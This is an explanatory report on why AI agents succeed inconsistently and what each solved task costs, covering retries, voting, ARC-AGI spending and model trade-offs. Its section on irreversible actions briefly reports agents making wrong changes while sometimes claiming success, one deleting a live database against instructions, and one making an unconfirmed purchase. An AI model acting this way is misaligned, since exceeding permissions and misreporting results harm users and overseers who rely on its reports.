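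### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tests whether randomness, unclear instructions or changes of plan explain why agents that operate a desktop computer succeed at a task in one run and fail in another. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in the benchmark OSWorld at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

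Removing randomness from the model's choice of tokens had mixed effects. Over three runs, repeat success rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the small model OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. Even a repeatable agent would still face changes in its environment. Cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeat success from 61.2% to 55.7%.

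The researchers got a larger improvement by rewriting each task to spell out what the grading program would check. In separate tests with the original instructions, they allowed up to five retries after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user on what was wrong. The table shows repeat success over three runs, counting retries as part of each run.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
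|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Rewriting the instructions helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more than allowing up to five retries, and it required no extra attempts. Some of their apparent unreliability therefore came from unclear requests, where the models made reasonable guesses that were right in some runs and wrong in others. Kimi 2.5 gained far more from retries.

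These results are probably close to the best case, because the rewritten instructions drew on the grading program and the simulated user knew the grading results. A real user may not know exactly what they want until they see a wrong result, and would have to notice every failure. All three models are also behind the current frontier.

Reusing a plan from earlier runs had less predictable effects. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model compare successful and failed runs, write a plan, and refine it after another round. When the instructions had already been clarified, the plan raised GPT-5's repeat success from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi 2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered to 66.2% after the second. They suspect that Claude's tendency to write code caused changes that the model comparing the runs could not see, so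 that model's advice was incomplete.

### Errors in long tasks

A long task tests whether success repeats, because many steps have to go right in a row. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and no step can be repaired, then a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 1,000-step task almost never does.

Real agents often do better than this. The models that Wan and colleagues tested succeeded on 93% of individual subtasks. On chains of 20 subtasks they succeeded 61% of the time, or 74% without the chains that no model ever passed. That was 33 percentage points above what multiplying the subtask success rates would predict. This may be partly because the chains were less demanding than their length suggests. Grading checked only the final goal and the earlier results it depended on, and successful runs typically needed just 14 calls for a nominal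 20 subtasks. Agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes. Multiplying step success rates therefore shows why long tasks are risky, but it doesn't reliably predict how often agents will succeed at a particular task.

When no mistake is tolerable, an alternative is to vote at every step instead of on the final result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their system asked a model for the next move and the resulting position until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the chance of choosing the right move is:

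step success = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

At p = 99%, requiring a lead of two votes raises the success rate of a 100-step task from 37% to 99%, with an average of about two model calls per step. For the million-move puzzle, a lead of three would give a success rate of 34%, and a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

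Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. They set the required lead at only three votes because the model's error rate on these moves was well below 1%. They discarded overlong or badly formatted answers, which tended to come from confused attempts and made the same step fail repeatedly. The system completed the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

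The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The prompt gave the model the full strategy, so it didn't have to work one out. Every step was small and about equally easy, and a short description of the disks contained all the information needed for the next step. Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, which made votes easy to count. The researchers could also measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct moves. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, so the experiment demonstrates a method of error correction rather than a practical way to solve the puzzle.

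*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the result as an example of a general principle, that breaking work into small steps and checking each one can stop errors from building up. However, its theory concerns sound checks, and voting is not a sound check. If p is 40% on some step, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of getting that step right to 23%, and a larger lead reduces it further.

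*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but in the larger versions it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13 pieces on each side, which takes 195 moves, those few error-prone moves kept the success rate at zero with or without voting.

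When votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé's method changed the question. It had the model predict eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, then combined its predictions for the move in doubt. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised success with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. The hard moves also differed between models, so a second model might get a move right where the first fails.

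### Actions that can't be undone

Relying on retries means assuming that a failed attempt leaves everything as it was. Benchmark designers ensure this artificially. Li, Ko and colleagues, for example, reset the company's records before every run and kept runs from sharing data. A real company can't do the same after an agent has refunded the wrong customer. A business that lets an agent work directly on live records therefore can't get the coverage that Kimi-K3 or Qwen achieved on those tasks.

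The damage can be hard to notice. In about 10% of failed runs, averaged across models, the agent made a change that went through but was wrong, sometimes while reporting success. The share was 2% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% for the older o3-pro. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

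The effect on retries is easy to calculate. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, does permanent damage with probability h, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the agent retries until it either succeeds or does damage, its chance of ending in success is:

success without damage = p / (p + h)

This limit has the same form as the precision ceiling and is also lowest for weak skills. If half of all failures do damage, then however large the budget, a task with p = 80% can reach at most 89% success, and one with p = 20% at most 33%.

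The remedy is to repeat attempts before acting. An agent can rehearse on a copy of the records, or several attempts can each propose a change that must pass a check or get a person's approval before it takes effect. This lowers h without requiring a better model, though human approval takes time from the people the agent was supposed to relieve. Some actions, such as a conversation with a customer, can't be fully rehearsed because the other person's replies are part of the task.

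### A procedure for testing reliability

The test should use the exact model, set-up and budget that the user plans to deploy.

1. Collect tasks from the weak category, and reset everything between runs. Check the final result, the answer given to the user and any unwanted changes. In 77% of the failed runs on Wan and colleagues' long chains, leaving out those no model passed, the agent had done the work correctly and failed only in delivering the answer.
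2. Run each task at least five times, and more often if a failure would be expensive. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. Twenty out of twenty raise that limit to 86%, and it takes 59 out of 59 to reach 95%.
3. Repeat the runs with reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases per task. Keep these results separate from the runs with identical wording, so that sensitivity to wording doesn't look like randomness.
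4. Count the tasks that the model solves always, sometimes and never, and report repeat success for the number of runs that matters in practice.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs. Runs of one task resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. For Claude Opus 5 in Li, Ko and colleagues' test, it would have made the standard error about four times too small. If the model always solves half of 50 tasks, the 95% interval is still about 14 points either way, and only more tasks will narrow it much.
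6. To compare two settings, use the same tasks and count how many become consistently solved and how many stop being so. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply McNemar's test, which divides the squared difference between these counts by their sum and treats a result above 3.84 as significant. Ten tasks gained and two lost give 5.3, which passes. Eight gained and four lost give 1.3, which chance could easily produce.

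## Working out what each solved task costs

A model that passes a reliability test may still cost more than the work is worth. A user needs to know the cost per solved task, which is total spending, including failed attempts and checking, divided by the number of tasks solved correctly.

### Three measures of efficiency

Efficiency can mean three things, all taken from the budget curve described earlier. The first is the score at fixed spending, meaning the share of tasks a model solves when it may spend, say, $1 on each. The second is spending at fixed score, meaning the smallest budget at which the model reaches a chosen target. The third is the cost per solved task. An invented comparison of two models shows how these measures can rank the models differently.

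| Spending per task | A solves | B solves | A's cost per solved task | B's cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 30% | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| $10 | 55% | 80% | $18.18 | $12.50 |

A tester would choose A if spending were fixed at $1 and B if it were fixed at $10. B needs $10 to reach a target score of 80%, while A may never reach it, in which case A's spending at fixed score is undefined. A at $1 has the lowest cost per solved task, but it solves only half the tasks.

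The table's averages also don't show what each additional success costs. Raising B's budget from $1 to $10 adds $9 per task and solves 50 more tasks in every 100, so each additional solved task costs $18, compared with the average of $12.50.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) apply the third measure to single problems. They divide the average cost of an attempt by the probability that the attempt is correct. The result is infinite if the model can never solve the problem, so they include a human expert among the options and take the cheapest for each problem. No problem then costs more than hiring the expert.

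The cost per solved task across a whole category depends on whether failed tasks are retried. Suppose each attempt costs $1, half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and the other half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Trying each task once costs an average of $2 per solved task, and nine in ten of the solved tasks are easy ones. Retrying until every task is solved costs an average of $1.11 for an easy task and $10 for a hard one, or $5.56 overall. Someone who needs all the tasks done should budget $5.56 per task.

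### The bill for retrying

Let n be the average number of attempts needed for a success, and p the chance of success on each. The user always pays for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start:

n = 1 + (1 − p)n, so n = 1/p

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the check is perfect and free, a success costs c/p on average. At $1 per attempt, that is $2 when p is 50% and $50 when p is 2%. The cost is also harder to predict for the weaker skill, since at 2% one task in ten will need more than 114 attempts.

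Capping the number of attempts limits the total bill but doesn't change the average cost per solved task. With a cap of ten attempts at p = 2%, the user spends an average of $9.15 per task and solves 18% of the tasks, so each solved task still costs $50 on average.

Real checks cost money and make mistakes. Let v be the price of checking one answer and D the damage from acting on a wrong one, and let t and f again be the check's true and false acceptance rates. Each round then costs c + v, plus an expected f(1 − p)D in damage, and produces an accepted correct answer with probability tp. Dividing one by the other gives:

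cost per correct answer = [c + v + f(1 − p)D] / (tp)

The table shows the cost per solved task when each attempt costs $1, each check costs 50 cents and accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and each wrong answer causes $30 of damage.

| Part of the cost | p = 50% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | $2.22 | $55.56 |
| Checks | $1.11 | $27.78 |
| Damage from wrong answers | $3.33 | $163.33 |
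| Total | $6.67 | $246.67 |

Retrying is most expensive for the skills that most need repair. With a perfect, free check, each solved task cost 25 times as much for the weak skill as for the strong one. With the imperfect check, it costs 37 times as much. Two thirds of the weak skill's cost now comes from damage caused by wrong answers, because the check accepts more than five of them for every right one.

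If attempts are independent, majority voting can't bring the cost of a correct answer below c/p, because k attempts cost kc and include a correct answer with probability at most kp. In Erol and colleagues' tests on six benchmarks, voting among three or four answers never reduced the cost of a correct answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting because c/p assumes a perfect outside check, while voting needs none.

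Having a model revise its answer cut the cost by 25% on graduate-level science questions and by 7% on a test of social bias, but not at all on the other four benchmarks. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens it needed and stay within that number saved more, cutting the cost by 50% on the science questions and 67% on school mathematics. These tests all used models from 2024 without built-in reasoning, so the savings may not carry over to current models.

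### What token prices leave out

An agent rereads its growing record with each call, so the total number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the record itself. If it makes 50 calls and each adds 4,000 tokens, the final record is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read 5.1 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple that total. Artificial Analysis lists a price for GPT-6.2 Astra of $8 per million tokens, or $0.40 for cached text, which is text the provider has recently processed. The reading would cost about $41 without caching and $3.56 if all the repeated text qualified for the cached price.

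Failed attempts often cost more than successful ones. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested 19 open models on mathematics and science questions and found that 97% of the configurations used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. This is partly what one would expect, because hard questions take longer and produce more errors. But it means that a user who prices attempts from the successful ones will underestimate the bill. On average, (1 − p)/p failures precede each success, so:

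cost per solved task = cost of a success + [(1 − p)/p] × cost of a failure

If a success costs $1 and a failure $2, a solved task costs $3 at p = 50% and $99 at p = 2%.

Adamczewski and Bloom's test on open Erdős problems is an extreme case. Two of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost $218 and $247, but its attempts cost more than $220,000 in total and solved five problems, which is about $44,000 per solved problem.

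Repeated attempts also take time. A task with p = 2% needs 50 attempts on average, so if each takes ten minutes, running them in sequence takes more than eight hours. Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the user then pays for every attempt, including those that a sequential run would have skipped after the first success.

Human review can cost more than everything else. If a reviewer earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes per answer, checking each $1 attempt costs another $10. A solved task then costs $22 at a success rate of p = 50% and $550 at p = 2%, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

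Listed token prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of a task. A model with a lower token price can still cost more per task if it uses enough extra tokens. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol but cost only 75% more per task on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On coding tasks at maximum effort, Artificial Analysis found that the two cost about the same and that Astra scored two points higher, in results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Sol used enough extra tokens on those tasks to cancel out its lower price.

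The gap in cost per task can also be larger than the gap in token price. GPT-6.2 Sol's token price is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, but Artificial Analysis puts its cost per task at about 15% of Astra's for the same score.

### Buying a higher score with o3

The ARC-AGI tests are useful for studying these costs because their organizer, ARC Prize, publishes spending alongside scores. The first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of the colored-grid puzzles described earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview of OpenAI's o3 did on 100 of these puzzles at two levels of computation.

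| Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | about $34 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | about $5,200 |

Both runs used the same model, so the 11.8-point gain came from spending more on computation. Each additional solved puzzle cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 per puzzle.

Those dollar figures are estimates, since OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a comparable product, and it changed which product it used as new ones appeared. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed the smaller run at $200 per puzzle. The current figure for the same run is $26. This choice alone could change an estimate of how fast prices have fallen since 2024 by a factor of nearly eight.

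### Models, set-ups and spending on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games, but two months after the launch every frontier model tested still scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 at a cost of about $10,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

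The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The official set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

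ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra in both set-ups at every effort level. The table gives each run's score and total cost on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
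| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard set-up, the highest-scoring run was also the cheapest, while the run without reasoning cost nearly twice as much and scored little more than half as high. This is probably because a model that doesn't understand a game keeps making moves, and each move costs money. An agent's cost therefore depends partly on how well it does, whereas with o3, OpenAI chose the number of samples in advance.

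At maximum effort, the adapted set-up raised Astra's score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. ARC Prize also found that, across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both set-ups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster.

The new model mattered even more than the set-up. As The Next Web points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. When both used that set-up, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's set-up added the other 37. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored about 8 points higher than the earlier Astra in the standard set-up.

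This division is approximate. If the comparison had started by changing Sol's set-up, some of the 55 points would have been attributed to the set-up, because Sol also improved when it could keep its reasoning. The models may also have spent different amounts, but the results make it unlikely that extra spending was the main cause.

A set-up that helps on a benchmark may not help elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that every customer can use but not software built around the test. Users can turn on the general settings for other long tasks, but software with built-in knowledge of the benchmark's games won't help them process invoices.

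ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how few actions the player takes, so dividing cost by score doesn't give an exact cost per solved game. But a model that scored 99.9% must have solved nearly every game. The semi-private set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so that run cost about $342 per solved game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. If people completed every game they tried, a solved game would cost $18, about a nineteenth of Astra's cost. Some attempts failed, so the actual human cost is higher.

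### How fast prices are falling

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Erol and colleagues tracked the lowest cost of getting a correct answer from May 2024 to February 2025, with a human expert as the fallback. That cost halved about every 2.6 months on the competition problems in MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME. Their fitted curve levels off at a floor, and these rates apply only to the part of the cost above it, so they can't be extended indefinitely.

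More recent results give the following rough rates, calculated from the first and last price in each row.

| Level of performance | Earlier cost per task | Later cost per task | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | $26, December 2024 | $0.67, mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| At least 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | $30, December 2025 | $1.68, mid-2026 | 1.4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra's score on Artificial Analysis' index | Astra's cost, September 2026 | 15% of that, November 2026 | 0.9 months |

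The later price in the first two rows is for Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort, which cost less and also scored higher, at 88.0% and 62.2%.

The fastest rates probably overstate how quickly costs fall, because the first system to reach a score is rarely an economical one. The $30 result came from a special set-up by the company Poetiq. At launch, GPT-6 Astra only matched the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the index and cost 75% more per task. Measured from Sol's release in July, the cost fell by about three quarters in four months, halving roughly every two months. This rate is also approximate, because Artificial Analysis revised its index in between.

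The cost per solved task can fall because tokens get cheaper, models need fewer of them, or attempts succeed more often. Results from three Claude Opus models on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, illustrate the third cause.

| Model | Date of result | Cost per puzzle | Score | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | June 2025 | $1.93 | 8.6% | $22.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | $2.20 | 37.6% | $5.85 |
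| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | mid-2026 | $1.68 | 62.2% | $2.70 |

The cost of attempting a puzzle barely changed, but the cost of solving one fell by a factor of eight in about a year. Raising the success rate without raising the cost per attempt matters most for weak skills. In the retry example, halving token prices would reduce the costs of $2 and $50 to $1 and $25, so the weak skill would still be 25 times as expensive. Raising the weak skill's success rate from 2% to 20% would cut its cost from $50 to $5. The strong skill already succeeds 50% of the time, so even a perfect success rate would only cut its cost from $2 to $1.

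Not every weakness will become cheaper to repair at this rate. ARC-AGI is a famous target, and OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. A weakness that matters to only one company may get no such attention. Gains on an older test may also not carry over to a newer one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

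It is hard to say when an expensive repair will become affordable because its cost could fall at a range of rates. If retries cost $50 per solved task and a person does the same work for $10, the model will match the person's price in under five months if its cost halves every two months. If the cost halves every 7.1 months, as on AIME, it will take more than 16 months. If new models never improve on that task, only cheaper or fewer tokens can close the gap. Repeating a small pilot with each new model is more reliable than extrapolating from a benchmark.

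## Deciding between more attempts, a stronger model and a targeted fix

Even if more attempts are affordable, the money may be better spent on a single answer from a stronger model, or on a fix aimed at the cause of the failure, such as a tool or extra training.

### Cheaper models with more computation

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares extra computation with a stronger model by dollar cost. Its benchmark, SELF-POT, has 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming-contest problems, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. Five cheaper models attempted them: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5. Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, answered each task once. The costs include every model call, including those that judged or criticized answers.

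On mathematics and programming, the cheaper models worked in up to four ways:

- They answered once.
- They answered twice, with up to double the token allowance. A program then kept the more common answer in mathematics, or the code that passed more of the contest's public examples. (In mathematics this can hardly help, because the first answer wins a tie.)
- They answered three times and then judged their own answers, with up to four times the allowance.
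- They answered, criticized the answer and revised it, also with up to four times the allowance. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had enough room in their context for this.

In the apps and on the command line, where a bad attempt can leave lasting changes, the model instead either wrote two or four plans and carried out one, or reviewed its progress every two steps.

The table shows success rates and average costs per task for Flash, the strongest of the five.

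| Domain | Flash, one answer | Flash, best result with more computation | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77%, $0.051 | 87%, $0.176 | 95%, $0.103 |
| Programming | 99%, $0.013 | 99%, $0.027 | 93%, $0.028 |
| App workflows | 49%, $0.020 | 51%, $0.020 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Command line | 10%, $0.307 | 10%, $0.363 | 43%, $1.930 |

In mathematics, extra computation raised Flash's score by ten points, but Opus scored higher and cost about 40% less at DeepSeek's peak prices. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, which would bring Flash's cost down to $0.088 per problem, less than Opus. Each solved problem would then cost about the same with either model, roughly 10 to 11 cents, though Flash would still solve fewer.

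In programming, Flash scored 99% without extra computation, at about half the cost of Opus. Opus initially scored lower because the grading environment lacked numpy, a common numerical library that six of its seven failed answers used. With numpy installed, Opus also scored 99%. GLM-5 gained the most from a second answer, rising from 66% to 81%, but its users would have done better to switch models, since two answers cost $0.212 per task, sixteen times as much as a single answer from Flash.

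In the app workflows, extra planning barely helped Flash, and reviewing its progress reduced its successes from 78 to 55 of 160. Opus solved 148. The results for GPT-OSS and MiniMax are weak evidence about the value of planning, because these models usually failed to produce a valid plan or choice. With two plans, GPT-OSS failed this way in 117 of the 160 workflows and MiniMax in 159.

Each model ran each task only once per method. In mathematics, Flash solved six more problems and lost none, but this gain is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 44 comparisons. The allowances are upper limits, and actual costs differed. Judging and revision had the same limit in mathematics, but judging cost Flash 3.4 times as much as a single answer, and revision cost 1.9 times as much.

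A user with a reliable way to check answers could try Flash first and send only its failures to Opus. This would solve at least as many mathematics problems as Opus alone and, at the average prices in the table, cost about $0.075 per problem. It would be cheaper than using Opus alone unless the average cost of running Opus on the problems Flash fails were more than 2.2 times Opus's overall average. But such checks are rare for mathematics problems without known answers.

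### Losing correct answers during selection

On programming problems, the five models scored an average of 8.6 points lower when a judge chose among three answers than when they gave only one. To find out why, Yang and colleagues applied other selection rules to the saved programs.

| Selection rule | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 419 |
| Model judge | 376 |
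| Model judge, keeping the first available program if the judge fails | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
| Perfect choice among the saved programs | 457 |

The models had written enough correct programs, but the judge often returned no usable choice, and the set-up then submitted nothing. Submitting an available program in those cases recovered 61 correct submissions without another model call. Using the public examples to choose a program did better still, and it cut the cost by 12% to 49% because it needed no judge.

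These replays hold the candidates fixed, so they isolate the effect of selection, but they don't show how much results would vary with new answers. Contest examples are also an unusually good check. Selecting programs with them yielded a right one in 94 of the 98 sets that contained both right and wrong programs. In mathematics, which has no equivalent check, the judge selected 186 correct answers out of 292 and a majority vote selected 182, a difference small enough to be chance. The vote cost 12% to 21% less.

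When neither tests nor majority voting works, a more detailed check may help. *FineVerify* (2026) describes a method for questions that require a long search through documents. The method splits each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against the evidence for each. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while accuracy with majority voting barely changed because many wrong answers were plausible.

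### When revision pays

Revision can repair a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Let p be the share of initial answers that are right, r the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision corrects) and d the damage rate (the share of right answers that it spoils). Then:

accuracy after revision = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy:

change = (1 − p)r − pd

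This is positive exactly when r is greater than p(r + d), so revision helps only if:

p < r / (r + d)

Measurements in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) show how a system can cross this threshold as it keeps revising. The values in the last two columns come from the formulas above.

| Revision round | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Damage rate | Threshold r/(r + d) | Accuracy after |
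|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60.3% | 17.0% | 3.1% | 84.6% | 65.2% |
| Second | 65.1% | 14.9% | 3.4% | 81.4% | 68.1% |
| Third | 68.1% | 10.1% | 5.8% | 63.5% | 67.4% |

The first two rounds help because accuracy starts well below the threshold. By the third, repairs are rarer, probably because the earlier rounds fixed the easiest errors, and damage is more common. Another revision would therefore lower accuracy by about 0.7 points while adding to the user's bill.

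If revision repaired the same share of wrong answers (r) and spoiled the same share of right ones (d) for every skill, it would help weak skills most, since they have more errors to repair and fewer right answers to spoil. With r at 10% and d at 5%, accuracy would rise by 5.5 points on a skill at 30% and fall by 3.5 points on one at 90%. But a model that is bad at a skill may also be bad at repairing its mistakes. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-Next repaired none of its 29 wrong mathematics answers and spoiled one of 31 right ones. Flash repaired two of 14 failures and spoiled nothing, though one of those two was an empty answer that it filled in.

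These counts are too small to give precise rates. Even zero repairs out of 29 is compatible with a true repair rate of nearly 10%. A user should measure both rates on the weak skill itself. They can limit the harm from bad revisions by keeping the original answer unless an outside test favors the revision.

### Smaller models and more attempts

Some users can't switch to a larger model because it wouldn't fit in their computer's memory. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, tested whether such users can make up for a smaller model with retries. Parallel attempts are unusually cheap on a personal machine. To write each token, the processor has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it can use one reading for several answers at once. The time to write one more token of each of B answers is roughly:

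time = the larger of bP/β and 2BP/F

Here P is the number of weights, b the bytes each weight occupies, β the memory's speed in bytes per second and F the number of calculations per second. The first term, the time spent reading the weights, doesn't depend on B. The two terms are equal at B = bF/(2β), which is about 295 for 16-bit weights on Nvidia's H100 chip. Below that number, an extra answer adds little time, though the formula ignores some factors, such as the memory each answer needs for its own text. Customers of a cloud provider pay for every token, so each extra answer still adds to their bill.

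Galanti and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models from 2024. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version eight attempts and used public tests to choose among them, while the 32-billion-parameter version got one attempt.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt | Speed of the 7B run relative to the 32B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 times |
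| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 times |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 times |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 times |

The smaller model also needed less than a quarter of the large model's memory. But the comparison favors the smaller model because only it had tests to help. When a compressed version of the 7B model had to write its own tests, it reached 53.5% on BigCodeBench after 50 attempts, below the large model's single answer. With public tests it reached 67.9%.

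Lower numerical precision gave a similar result. Storing each weight of a 27-billion-parameter model in about one bit instead of 16 lowered its single-attempt scores by 2 to 8 points, and two to four attempts made up the loss on all four benchmarks. The compressed model used less memory, but on three of the four benchmarks those attempts took longer than one attempt by the original model.

In these tests, retries could substitute for a larger model only where the smaller model could still write a correct program. On LiveCodeBench, 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the tasks.

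### Tools for a specific cause

When a model keeps making the same mistake, a tool can help much more than more reasoning. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested models on 1,391 visual puzzles, about half with realistic images and half with abstract shapes. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from medium to high reasoning effort added 3.6 points on the abstract puzzles and 0.9 on the realistic ones, but its scores on three-dimensional puzzles fell by about five points. Giving OpenAI's older o3 a tool that let it crop, zoom and rotate images and run code raised its average on realistic images from 55.8% to 82.7%.

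The tool helped most on puzzles that required manipulating an object. It raised o3's score on realistic three-dimensional puzzles from 48.6% to 96.4%, about the human level, and on realistic rotation puzzles from 40.2% to 91.8%. The newer Sol, without the tool, scored 35.1% on the rotation puzzles at both effort settings. On abstract three-dimensional puzzles, o3 scored only 35.2% even with the tool, while people scored 85%. Each condition ran once. Using the tool also took more computation, so the gain isn't due to image manipulation alone.

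Understanding why a tool works can lead to a fix that needs less computation. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) studied questions that three small open models got wrong at first but right after zooming in. In the harshest condition, the models first saw an image with one seventeenth of its original pixels. Enlarging the relevant part of this blurry image, without adding detail, fixed 47% to 73% of these failures, while enlarging a random part fixed 1% to 3%.

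The models had therefore usually received enough detail, but it was encoded in too few tokens for them to use. A user can try enlarging the relevant region before switching to sharper images. The researchers marked that region in advance, but a model working alone would have to find it.

Some models also need training before they use tools well. *ToolVision* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose and use visual tools. Its average error in counting objects fell from 44.7 to 11.6, and its score on questions about scientific figures rose from 58.3 to 74.5.

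### Better instructions

A model may be generally capable of a task but not know the procedure specialists follow. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents folders of expert instructions, some with scripts and examples, for work such as analyzing scientific signals. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and set-up, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In the same set-up, the open-weight GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% of tasks with the folders, while the stronger GPT-5.5 solved 51.5% without them.

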